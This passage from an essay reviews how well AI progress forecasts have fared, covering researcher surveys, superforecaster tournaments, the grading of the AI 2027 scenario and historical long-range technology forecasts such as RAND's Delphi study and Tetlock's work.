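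Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the answers in February 2023. He judged that 10 milestones had been reached, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9, so they were nearly right about the overall speed of the field. He also calculated that their Brier score of 0.21 would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

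A score of 0.21 isn't impressive, though. Someone who knew only that 31% of the milestones came true, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. Levermore's method was hard on the researchers because he rounded their probabilities down, so a 40% chance counted as 10%. Even so, they were clearly better at predicting how many milestones would be reached than which ones.

Of the eight milestones that the researchers had given at least an even chance by then, four had happened. The four that had not were beating people at three kinds of game (StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after 20 minutes of practice) and folding laundry as well as a shop assistant. Six milestones that the researchers had thought less likely than not had also happened. Five of those involved language, speech or code, and the sixth was making video of a scene from a new angle.

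The sharpest contrast is between laundry and simple programming. One milestone was writing short, readable Python code for an algorithm such as quicksort, given only a specification and some examples. The median date for this was 8.2 years away, in the second half of 2024, and Levermore judged that AI could already do it in February 2023. The median date for laundry was 5.6 years away, in early 2022, and it passed without a robot that could do the job. So the researchers expected robots to fold shirts more than two years before machines could write a sorting program, and they had the order wrong. (They also gave machines an even chance of being able to drive a truck by 2027, which is still to come.)

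Levermore's judgments are debatable. For example, three months after ChatGPT came out, he counted writing a good high-school essay as not yet feasible. He thought the true number of milestones reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15. If it was 15, the researchers would appear to have consistently underestimated the pace of progress.

The forecasts certainly look too slow on mathematics. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to take 43 years to routinely produce theorems worthy of a top journal. When Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group in 2023, that estimate had fallen to 22 years, and the group expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years later. The survey required AI to work without further human input, so whether the proof strictly qualifies may depend on how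 much people contributed, but 2050 is no longer a sensible date for this milestone. The 2023 group also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, ten years before AI solved a famous problem, which is much the same mistake as the one about laundry and Python.

These results are little guide to the same researchers' dates for human-level AI, because those dates have moved almost independently of the milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) resurveyed in 2019 people who had answered in 2016. Many milestones had moved closer, including a machine-written bestseller by at least fifteen years, but the median date for human-level AI had moved further away, from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the human-level date moved closer by 13 years, although the 32 milestones common to both surveys moved closer by only one year on average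 and 11 of them moved further away. Either result would be hard to explain if researchers derived their date for human-level AI from their milestone dates.

### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that both groups had underestimated AI.

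The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three benchmarks. The Brier scores below are calculated from those probabilities.

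| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Anyone who always answered 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. That comparison is a little unfair for the three benchmarks, because the event "a score at least this high" was defined after the score was known. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's probability for such an event is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so their Brier score would average one third. The experts averaged 0.50 on the three benchmarks and the superforecasters 0.77, so both did badly even by this standard.

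All four results depended on language models getting better at reasoning much faster than people expected in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who didn't foresee that was bound to get all four wrong, so the errors shouldn't count as four separate failures.

The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress were far too optimistic about climate technology, where progress depends on building large physical plants. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

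Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public but failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Metaculus, which also combines many people's forecasts, found that its predictions on 152 AI questions comfortably beat naive baselines. However, this is the site's assessment of itself, and forecasts that beat a naive baseline can still consistently underestimate or overestimate the speed of progress.

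Experts on the institute's later panel made the same kind of mistake about programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though later scores could be lower because the problems change every few months.

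In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but they seem to have learned faster from past errors. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### One year ahead, by people who expected AI soon

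The tournament's participants mostly did not expect human-level AI any time soon. In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from a very different group of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

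| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
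| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the starting scores jumped within weeks because OpenAI announced a new model, o3, just after the survey opened.

The forecasts for research problems and hard mathematics were almost exactly right. On the hacking contests, forecasters expected AI to gain 27 points, and it gained 47. Some forecasters reasoned that companies would keep quiet about high scores, since these would invite scrutiny, and some just thought the test looked hard and didn't extend the trend. The median forecaster was too optimistic only on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found no very good explanation for this. At most a tenth of the problems were faulty, and 87% had been solved by at least one model, so a score closer to 90% was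 possible.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which they put too low. Roughly 40% of the shortfall came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure that was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the median forecaster's expected growth of 3.4 times would have raised that to about $22 billion. The rest of the shortfall came from underestimating growth, even though the forecasters were more excited about AI than almost anybody else.

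The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mainly because forecasters doubted that a chatbot could give a novice real help in making a weapon. (A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.)

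The forecasters greatly overestimated public concern about technology. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to rise to 2%, but it barely changed.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, made somewhat different errors. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported having been too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue, with a prediction of about $17 billion. Critics usually say the opposite of AI enthusiasts, that they are right about test scores but wrong about whether people will pay for the product.

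### Computing the pace of a scenario

*AI 2027* predicted a sequence of events, all of which could happen but on the wrong dates. Grading each prediction separately would miss this, so the scenario's authors estimate a pace, meaning how fast the world is moving through the sequence. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, a leading company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. Growth that took two months in the scenario therefore took six in reality, about a third of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion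 for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That number depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. The project grouped its 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule but which it considered less informative about AI's abilities. This choice seems right, and it makes the forecast look less accurate than the alternatives would.

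The scenario has AI taking over all coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, which moves the date to December 2027. Superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters thought even these dates were too early because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved both back by a further six months to a year.

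By August 2026 they put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the rise came from real progress, but they had also stopped counting some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lowered the average. It is hard to tell how much of the rise this accounts for. One of their worst remaining errors was again overestimating how much public attention to AI would grow, at least according to the poll they had chosen to measure it.

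A pace below 1 doesn't by itself make the authors bad forecasters, because their own median dates were later than the scenario's and they expected progress to be somewhat slower than it described. They graded themselves, although they published every number. Such a grade can also change easily. METR's time horizons were at 66% of the pace shown on the graph that originally accompanied the scenario, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected version, made after the authors found an error in the original.

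### Predictions that people post online

The harshest assessment of AI forecasts is a yearly evaluation on the forum LessWrong. Taylor listed twelve predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025, and nine of them were overestimates. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human. One person expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months, and another expected a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 37%. The list also includes Dario Amodei's forecast about code. The only clear underestimate was Taylor's own, about a word puzzle. The skeptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI would complete more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones.

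Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect a lot from it. AI Impacts described the same bias in public dates for human-level AI. It can make nearly every posted prediction too high even if people's guesses are right on average. The surveys by Grace and colleagues and by AI Digest largely avoid it, because people answered the same questions whatever they expected, and neither shows the same lopsided result.

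In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.0001 for a skeptic who had said 1%. AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, eleven months after McLau's deadline and about 24 years before 2050, when the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected such a result. Anyone who concluded from the failed prediction in January 2026 that AI was nowhere near such a proof was wrong.

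Scoring a forecast at its deadline treats a near miss the same as a forecast that was nowhere close. That is appropriate for deciding whether someone's 60% deserves trust, and McLau's probably doesn't, but not for estimating how fast AI is advancing.

The boldest of the predictions that Taylor collected for 2026 are about to fail in the same way. Emad Mostaque, who founded the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, predicted that AI would probably be able to do any job at a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person, but it still can't with less than a month to go. Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 came true some months early, if METR's 50% time horizon is the test. Ryan Greenblatt expected that horizon to double about every 170 days, but METR's latest estimate is closer to 110. Predictions about measurable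 things have been much more accurate than predictions about AGI, and they have tended to underestimate the speed of progress.

### Who was too fast and who was too slow

| Forecasters | Too slow on | About right on | Too fast on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Code, answering questions | The number of milestones reached | Games, laundry |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Famous mathematical problems | | |
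| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Olympiad mathematics, language benchmarks | | Climate technology |
| AI Digest's forecasters, 2025 | Revenue, hacking, weapons risk | Research problems, hard mathematics | Fixing software problems, public concern |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | | Revenue, time horizons | Company valuation, fixing software problems, public attention |
| People posting about 2025 | | | AGI, jobs |

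The direction of the error depends heavily on the subject. Forecasters have underestimated progress in mathematics, hacking and most programming, where a computer can check the answer. They have overestimated progress in robotics, and they expected the public to start worrying sooner than it did. Fixing software problems is an exception to the pattern, since a computer can check those answers too.

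Forecasters who thought human-level AI was decades away mostly expected too little progress, while those who thought it was two years away mostly expected too much. The 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey, whose median date for human-level AI was 2030, came closest on benchmarks. That is some evidence for their view of how fast AI improves, but much weaker evidence for the 2030 date. As Epoch AI notes, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Within the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

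Lead time also matters. Most of the good forecasts in the table looked one year ahead, and the worst looked at least three years ahead.

In 2026, even forecasters who expected rapid progress have started to underestimate it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were too fast in 2025 but too slow in August 2026. Cotra's were too high on benchmarks in 2025 but soon proved too low on time horizons. This could be the start of a consistent tendency to underestimate progress, or 2026 could be an unusually fast year.

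### Results that could settle the direction

More forecasts about the same year won't help much in showing whether forecasters are biased, because the same surprises affect them all. Even if forecasters had no bias and each year's error were equally likely to go in either direction, the errors would all go the same way over five years about 6% of the time. Somebody therefore needs to ask the same kind of people the same questions every year until about 2030. AI Digest's survey could do this. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second round, with answers due at the end of December.

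Cotra's list for 2026 is designed to catch errors in both directions. It names five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, such as organizing a child's birthday party, and five that it probably would not, such as organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra was about 80% sure of each, and so expected one mistake in each group. More mistakes than that in the first group would mean the forecasts were too fast, and more in the second would mean they were too slow. In mathematics, Cotra expected AI to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and AFP reported that two Chinese companies' systems got full marks in July. Cotra also thought AI would probably not write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal from scratch, which looks too cautious after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

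In spring 2026 the experts, superforecasters and members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel all expected the longest 80% time horizon to be between 3 and 4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5. A rough conversion of METR's latest figure suggests that it is already about seven hours. If so, all three groups' eight-month forecasts were too low by a factor of two, though the comparison is imprecise because METR has changed its tasks.

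Regrading the 2016 survey would take little work and would probably be the most informative step. The 20 milestones that the surveyed researchers thought more likely than not within ten years came due in mid-2026. Another grader could check Levermore's more debatable calls, and the new grades would show whether progress in robotics and games has caught up with the forecasts or still lags behind them.

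The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will have made another very large error. If he hasn't, the two groups' Brier scores on the question will differ by less than 0.01, which will be almost no help in deciding which group to trust.

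## How well anyone has forecast technology ten to fifteen years ahead

Forecasters have lately done quite well at predicting AI benchmark results one year ahead. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2041 covers fifteen years, which gives small errors much longer to grow. Suppose one forecaster thinks that some measure of AI's ability doubles every four months, and another thinks it doubles every five. After a year their predictions differ by a factor of 1.5, and it could be hard to tell who was right. After ten years they differ by a factor of 64, and after fifteen by a factor of 512.

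The error in the date grows more slowly. If human-level AI needed three more doublings, the two forecasters would expect it in 12 and 15 months. If it needed thirty, they would expect it in 10 and 12.5 years. An error of that size is tolerable, but the calculation assumes that growth stays steady and that thirty doublings is the right number. An accurate forecast for next year doesn't test either assumption, so someone who forecasts well one year ahead may not do so fifteen years ahead. The best evidence of long-range skill comes from long-range forecasts whose target dates have passed.

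### The RAND survey of 1964

The best-known early attempt to forecast technology systematically was a survey at the RAND Corporation. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 35 worked at RAND. They divided the experts into six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. Between rounds the experts saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for unusual ones, and could change their minds without arguing face to face. This procedure became known as the Delphi method.

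For each development, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave it a 50 percent chance of having happened. The typical dates for machines were very early. The science panel expected automatic translation between 1971 and 1975. The automation panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce before 1980, and household and sewer-inspection robots to be widespread before 1990. It also expected a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median date was 1990, and the middle half of answers ran from 1984 to 2000. Machines first did this in the 2020s, more than thirty years after the median date.

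The automation panel was less confident at first. Its original question was when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the IQ test, then explained that the machine only had to answer printed questions. The experts appeared to converge, with three-quarters of the final-round answers at 2000 or earlier, but the question had become much easier.

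Experts in the survey also disagreed more about more distant events. For an event with a median date *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about ⅔*x* to 1⅔*x*, or from 10 to 25 years for a median of 15. Some panels also gave a later date by which they were 90% confident the event would happen, typically 1.8 times as far away as their first date. For the IQ test, this ratio gives about 2011, and no such machine existed by then either.

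Later reviewers judged the survey more favorably than these dates justify. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, reviewed his own study and listed translation among the forecasts that were "on target", along with artificial organs and oral contraceptives. His misses included fusion power and a manned landing on Mars. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* on RAND's website, also counted translation as a success. But the panel had expected it by the mid-1970s, and good machine translation took about forty years longer. If reviewers ignore the dates, a forecast of almost any technology that people want and that is physically possible will eventually count as a success, even if it was wrong by decades.

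Vague wording makes this easier. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a central data store with "wide access", which the panel expected between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. He also objects to a forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, since nobody can say what would count. The panel had answered a fairly exact question about a score of 150, but the summary of its answers made the forecast vague.

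### Forecasts that others have scored

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from a range of fields to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if the average rating was "okay" or better. About 45% met that standard, including the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation for months or years was among the worst forecasts.

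Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered several readings of this remark and concluded that Kahn and Wiener expected about that share of the list to come true. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% happened, their average Brier score was 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. Nearly half of a set of quite radical ideas came true within 33 years, so the list was not foolish, but Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

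The most encouraging result comes from a US Army study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed yet. A technology counted if any developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests, or one on sale or in experimental use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts averaged 0.76, with 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and communications, and 0.65 for physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles. Albright had found the same split in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the items on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of the rest.

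That pattern should give people who forecast AI some hope, but 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge and removed the caveats from the others. They changed "X may be possible if research goes well" to "X will be available", so the study can't show whether the forecasters were as confident as they should have been. It also doesn't account for how easy each forecast was to make. Precision-guided mortar rounds, for example, were fairly easy to predict in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti didn't count the important technologies that all five sources missed, though they acknowledge that missing one is just as serious a failure.

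They also cite a much worse result from Fye and colleagues in 2013, who found that 38% or 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead. To count as successful, a forecast could miss the event's date by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, or four and a half years for a fifteen-year forecast.

The 76% and 14% figures differ partly because the two studies asked different questions. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by a given year, so a forecast still counted as correct if the technology appeared fifteen years early, while Fye and colleagues asked whether it arrived near the predicted date. People seem to be much better at predicting which technologies will exist in twenty years than when each will arrive, and a timeline for human-level AI is a forecast of an arrival date.

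Expertise may not help much in forecasting technology. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true, and specialists in a technology did no better than other people. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

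### World politics over 25 years

All of these studies graded old statements that nobody had designed for scoring. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used the better method of collecting forecasts first and scoring them once the outcomes were known. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists in world politics for probabilities that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 or 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

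The 25-year nuclear forecasts were remarkably good at separating countries that acquired nuclear weapons from those that did not. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the team's reply to its commentators, gives a 97% chance that specialists had rated a random country from the first group as more likely to acquire them than a random country from the second. For generalists the chance was 89%, and guessing would give 50%. The figure for border changes over only five years was 86%, so some things are easier to forecast 25 years ahead than others are five years ahead.

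This measure tests only whether forecasters put countries in the right order. Someone who gave 40% to every country that later got the bomb and 30% to every other country would score 100%, while predicting dozens of nuclear powers that never appeared. Tetlock's team also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and AI has not been changing slowly. Human-level AI is also a single event, with no list of countries to rank, so the probability itself and how it is spread over the years matter instead.

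The team also found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range. If the same holds for technology, long-range forecasts are more likely to hold up in fields where experts clearly beat outsiders at one year. The evidence for AI is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts forecast AI results on mathematics and language benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters did, but both groups did badly.

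As of 2019, Muehlhauser had looked for but not found a study that scored a large and varied set of forecasts at ten years or more without serious flaws. He had commissioned one himself, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which set out to check at least 400 old forecasts, but he found its results hard to learn from too. The usual problems were that forecasts were vague and gave no probabilities, forecasters had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check, and there was no simple baseline to beat. Without a baseline, a forecaster can build an excellent record by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Tetlock's work came closest to this standard, but nearly all the accuracy results Tetlock published in 2005 were for forecasts of five years or less. The 2024 results fill part of that gap, for two topics in politics.

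No one has shown whether people can reliably predict, fifteen years ahead, when a new technology will arrive. Some forecasts have been too optimistic and others too cautious. The Oak Ridge researchers who expected machines to write most of their own code by 2040, for example, were too cautious.

### Old dates for human-level AI that are nearly due

A few well-known forecasts of human-level AI, made at least ten years ahead, have now reached their dates or will soon.

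The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium in 1993 that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". He added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, though if today's methods turn out to be enough, someone could argue that the means already existed. His second prediction is easier to judge. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. But the window is 26 years wide, so even a success would be only moderate evidence of skill. If human-level AI had been equally likely to arrive in any year of the century after 1993, a window that size would have had about a one in four chance of including it.

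In 2006, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity — If We Really, Really Try". Nothing close to human-level AI existed in 2016, so the title was a poor guide for anyone who took it at face value. Goertzel could argue that people hadn't tried hard enough, and he might be right, because companies began spending on AI at today's scale only in the 2020s. But the forecast can't be scored, because he didn't specify how much effort was needed for the ten years to begin.

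Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was much more exact. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. The first date passed without it, as a 10% forecast should lead us to expect. The second is two years away. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the 2028 result will be more useful for comparing Legg with other forecasters than for judging him alone. Someone who in 2011 gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028 will score 0.81 if it arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't.

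Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. In 2002 he made a public bet against Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who wagered that "By 2029 no computer … will have passed the Turing Test". Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Language models have already fooled most judges in conversations of about five minutes, so Kurzweil could well win. A win wouldn't settle whether human-level AI had arrived, because a machine can talk like a person for two hours and still be unable to do many jobs. Kurzweil's other long-range forecasts have often been wrong, and volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong rated more than half of his 1999 predictions for 2019 as false.

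If human-level AI arrives around 2028 or 2029, Legg and Kurzweil will deserve some of the praise they get for their foresight. But between 1990 and 2012 dozens of people published dates, and somebody will have named the right year, whichever it is. People cite Legg and Kurzweil so often partly because their dates now look plausible, while few people quote the forecasters who said 2015 or 2070.

### What moving dates can show

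A date fifteen years away can't be checked yet, so critics often look at how a forecaster's dates have moved. A sound test of this kind is whether the moves were predictable. A rational forecaster's probabilities will change, often by a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction in advance. A forecaster who expects to be persuaded of an earlier date next year should adopt that date now. For example, suppose someone gives human-level AI a 35% chance by 2036 and expects next year's news to change this to either 55% or 25%, with equal probability. The average of those is 40%, so the forecaster should say 40% today.

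The rule applies to probabilities, and median dates behave a little differently. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years has a median five years away. If a year passes with no AI and no other news, the chance for the remaining four years is 40/90, or 44%, so the median date moves later. As long as human-level AI has not arrived, median dates should tend to move later unless something surprising happens.

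Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo have published enough dates to try this on.

| When | Cotra's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | | 2050 |
| September 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | | 2030 |
| August 2021 | | 2029 |
| August 2022 | 2040 | |
| December 2022 | | 2027 |
| November 2023 | 2036 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | | 2028 |
| January 2026 | | 2030 |

Cotra's first two dates are for "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her third is for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people were then doing remotely. Kokotajlo's dates are for AGI, which he now defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

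Cotra's median moved closer both times. That alone means little, since two unbiased moves go in the same direction half the time. The probabilities are more informative. In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and in 2022 a 35% chance. That change is well within what a perfectly calibrated forecaster might do on learning something, because up to 43% of such a forecaster's 15% forecasts could later rise to 35%. Of the forecasts that rise that far, 35% must come true. If they are a share *q* of all the 15% forecasts, the ones that come true make up 0.35*q* of the total. This cannot exceed the 15% that come true altogether, so *q* is at most 43%.

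Kokotajlo's early moves are harder to excuse. Between 2018 and November 2020, a period that included the release of GPT-3, he moved his median forty years closer. If his 2018 forecast gave AGI about a 10% chance by 2030, a calibrated forecaster would have at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising that to 50%. More likely, he had little basis for the 2018 date. Since November 2020 his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030, moving both earlier and later. In November 2026 the group's estimates of the chance of such AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, and he is its most bullish member, so his median is probably back in 2027. That would put it roughly where it was six years earlier, so his date has not kept receding.

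That makes his November 2020 forecast one of the more interesting on record. Before ChatGPT, and when Cotra's median was 2050, his median was 2030. If AGI arrives within a couple of years of 2030, he will have a good claim to skill at forecasting ten years ahead, though based on only one event.

Kokotajlo already has a good record at five years. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. Thane (2025), who went back to it to decide how far to trust *AI 2027*, found it "surprisingly prescient" about reasoning models, the many disappointing apps built on language models, and the trouble AI had in acting on its own. This is again a judgment made in hindsight, by one reader who was already impressed. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the scenario about right at the time, so part of his advantage was paying attention to the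 right things early. He also thought *AI 2027* was more speculative, because it forecasts what happens after AI begins to speed up its own development, while the earlier scenario only extended fairly ordinary trends.

The movements don't show that the current dates are right. Forecasters read the same papers and react to the same new models, so they can all move toward 2030 and all be wrong. The movements also don't show that medians will keep getting closer, because if forecasters could predict that, they should already have changed their dates.

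### Making a fifteen-year forecast checkable

A forecaster who names 2041 can let readers check the forecast much sooner by predicting earlier milestones and saying how each result would change it. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 50% chance by the end of 2041 and the automated coder a 70% chance by the end of 2030. They say the 50% would rise to 65% if the automated coder arrives by then and fall to 15% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 15% = 50%. At the start of 2031, readers can score the 70% forecast. If the automated coder hasn't arrived, they can also see whether the forecaster lowers the 2041 estimate to 15% or justifies keeping it at 50%.

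The AI Futures Project's dates reasonably assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a forecast with a condition also needs a test for whether the condition held and a probability that it will hold. Without both, it can end up like Goertzel's forecast. The forecaster should also name someone else to judge the result and keep the original wording where people can find it.

Even good milestones would test only the early part of the path. Showing skill at fifteen years would take more forecasts than people might expect. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a set of events and is perfectly calibrated, while a rival says 50% every time. Their average Brier scores would be 0.21 and 0.25. Results on single questions vary so much that it would take about 84 unrelated questions before the gap was twice its standard error. Questions about AI are related, because one surprise about how quickly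 models improve can settle most of them at once. So the set would have to cover many technologies, from batteries to vaccines. The same people would also have to answer one-year questions, to show whether the best forecasters at one year were still the best at fifteen.

Some of the data needed to judge long-range forecasts already exists. The last of Tetlock's forecasts come due in 2026. In 2019, Muehlhauser's colleagues were recording long-range probabilities about the grants they made, though he admitted that many of these forecasts were too imprecise to judge. For AI, the 2016 survey of researchers includes ten-year forecasts.

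## Whether automated programming leads on to human-level AI

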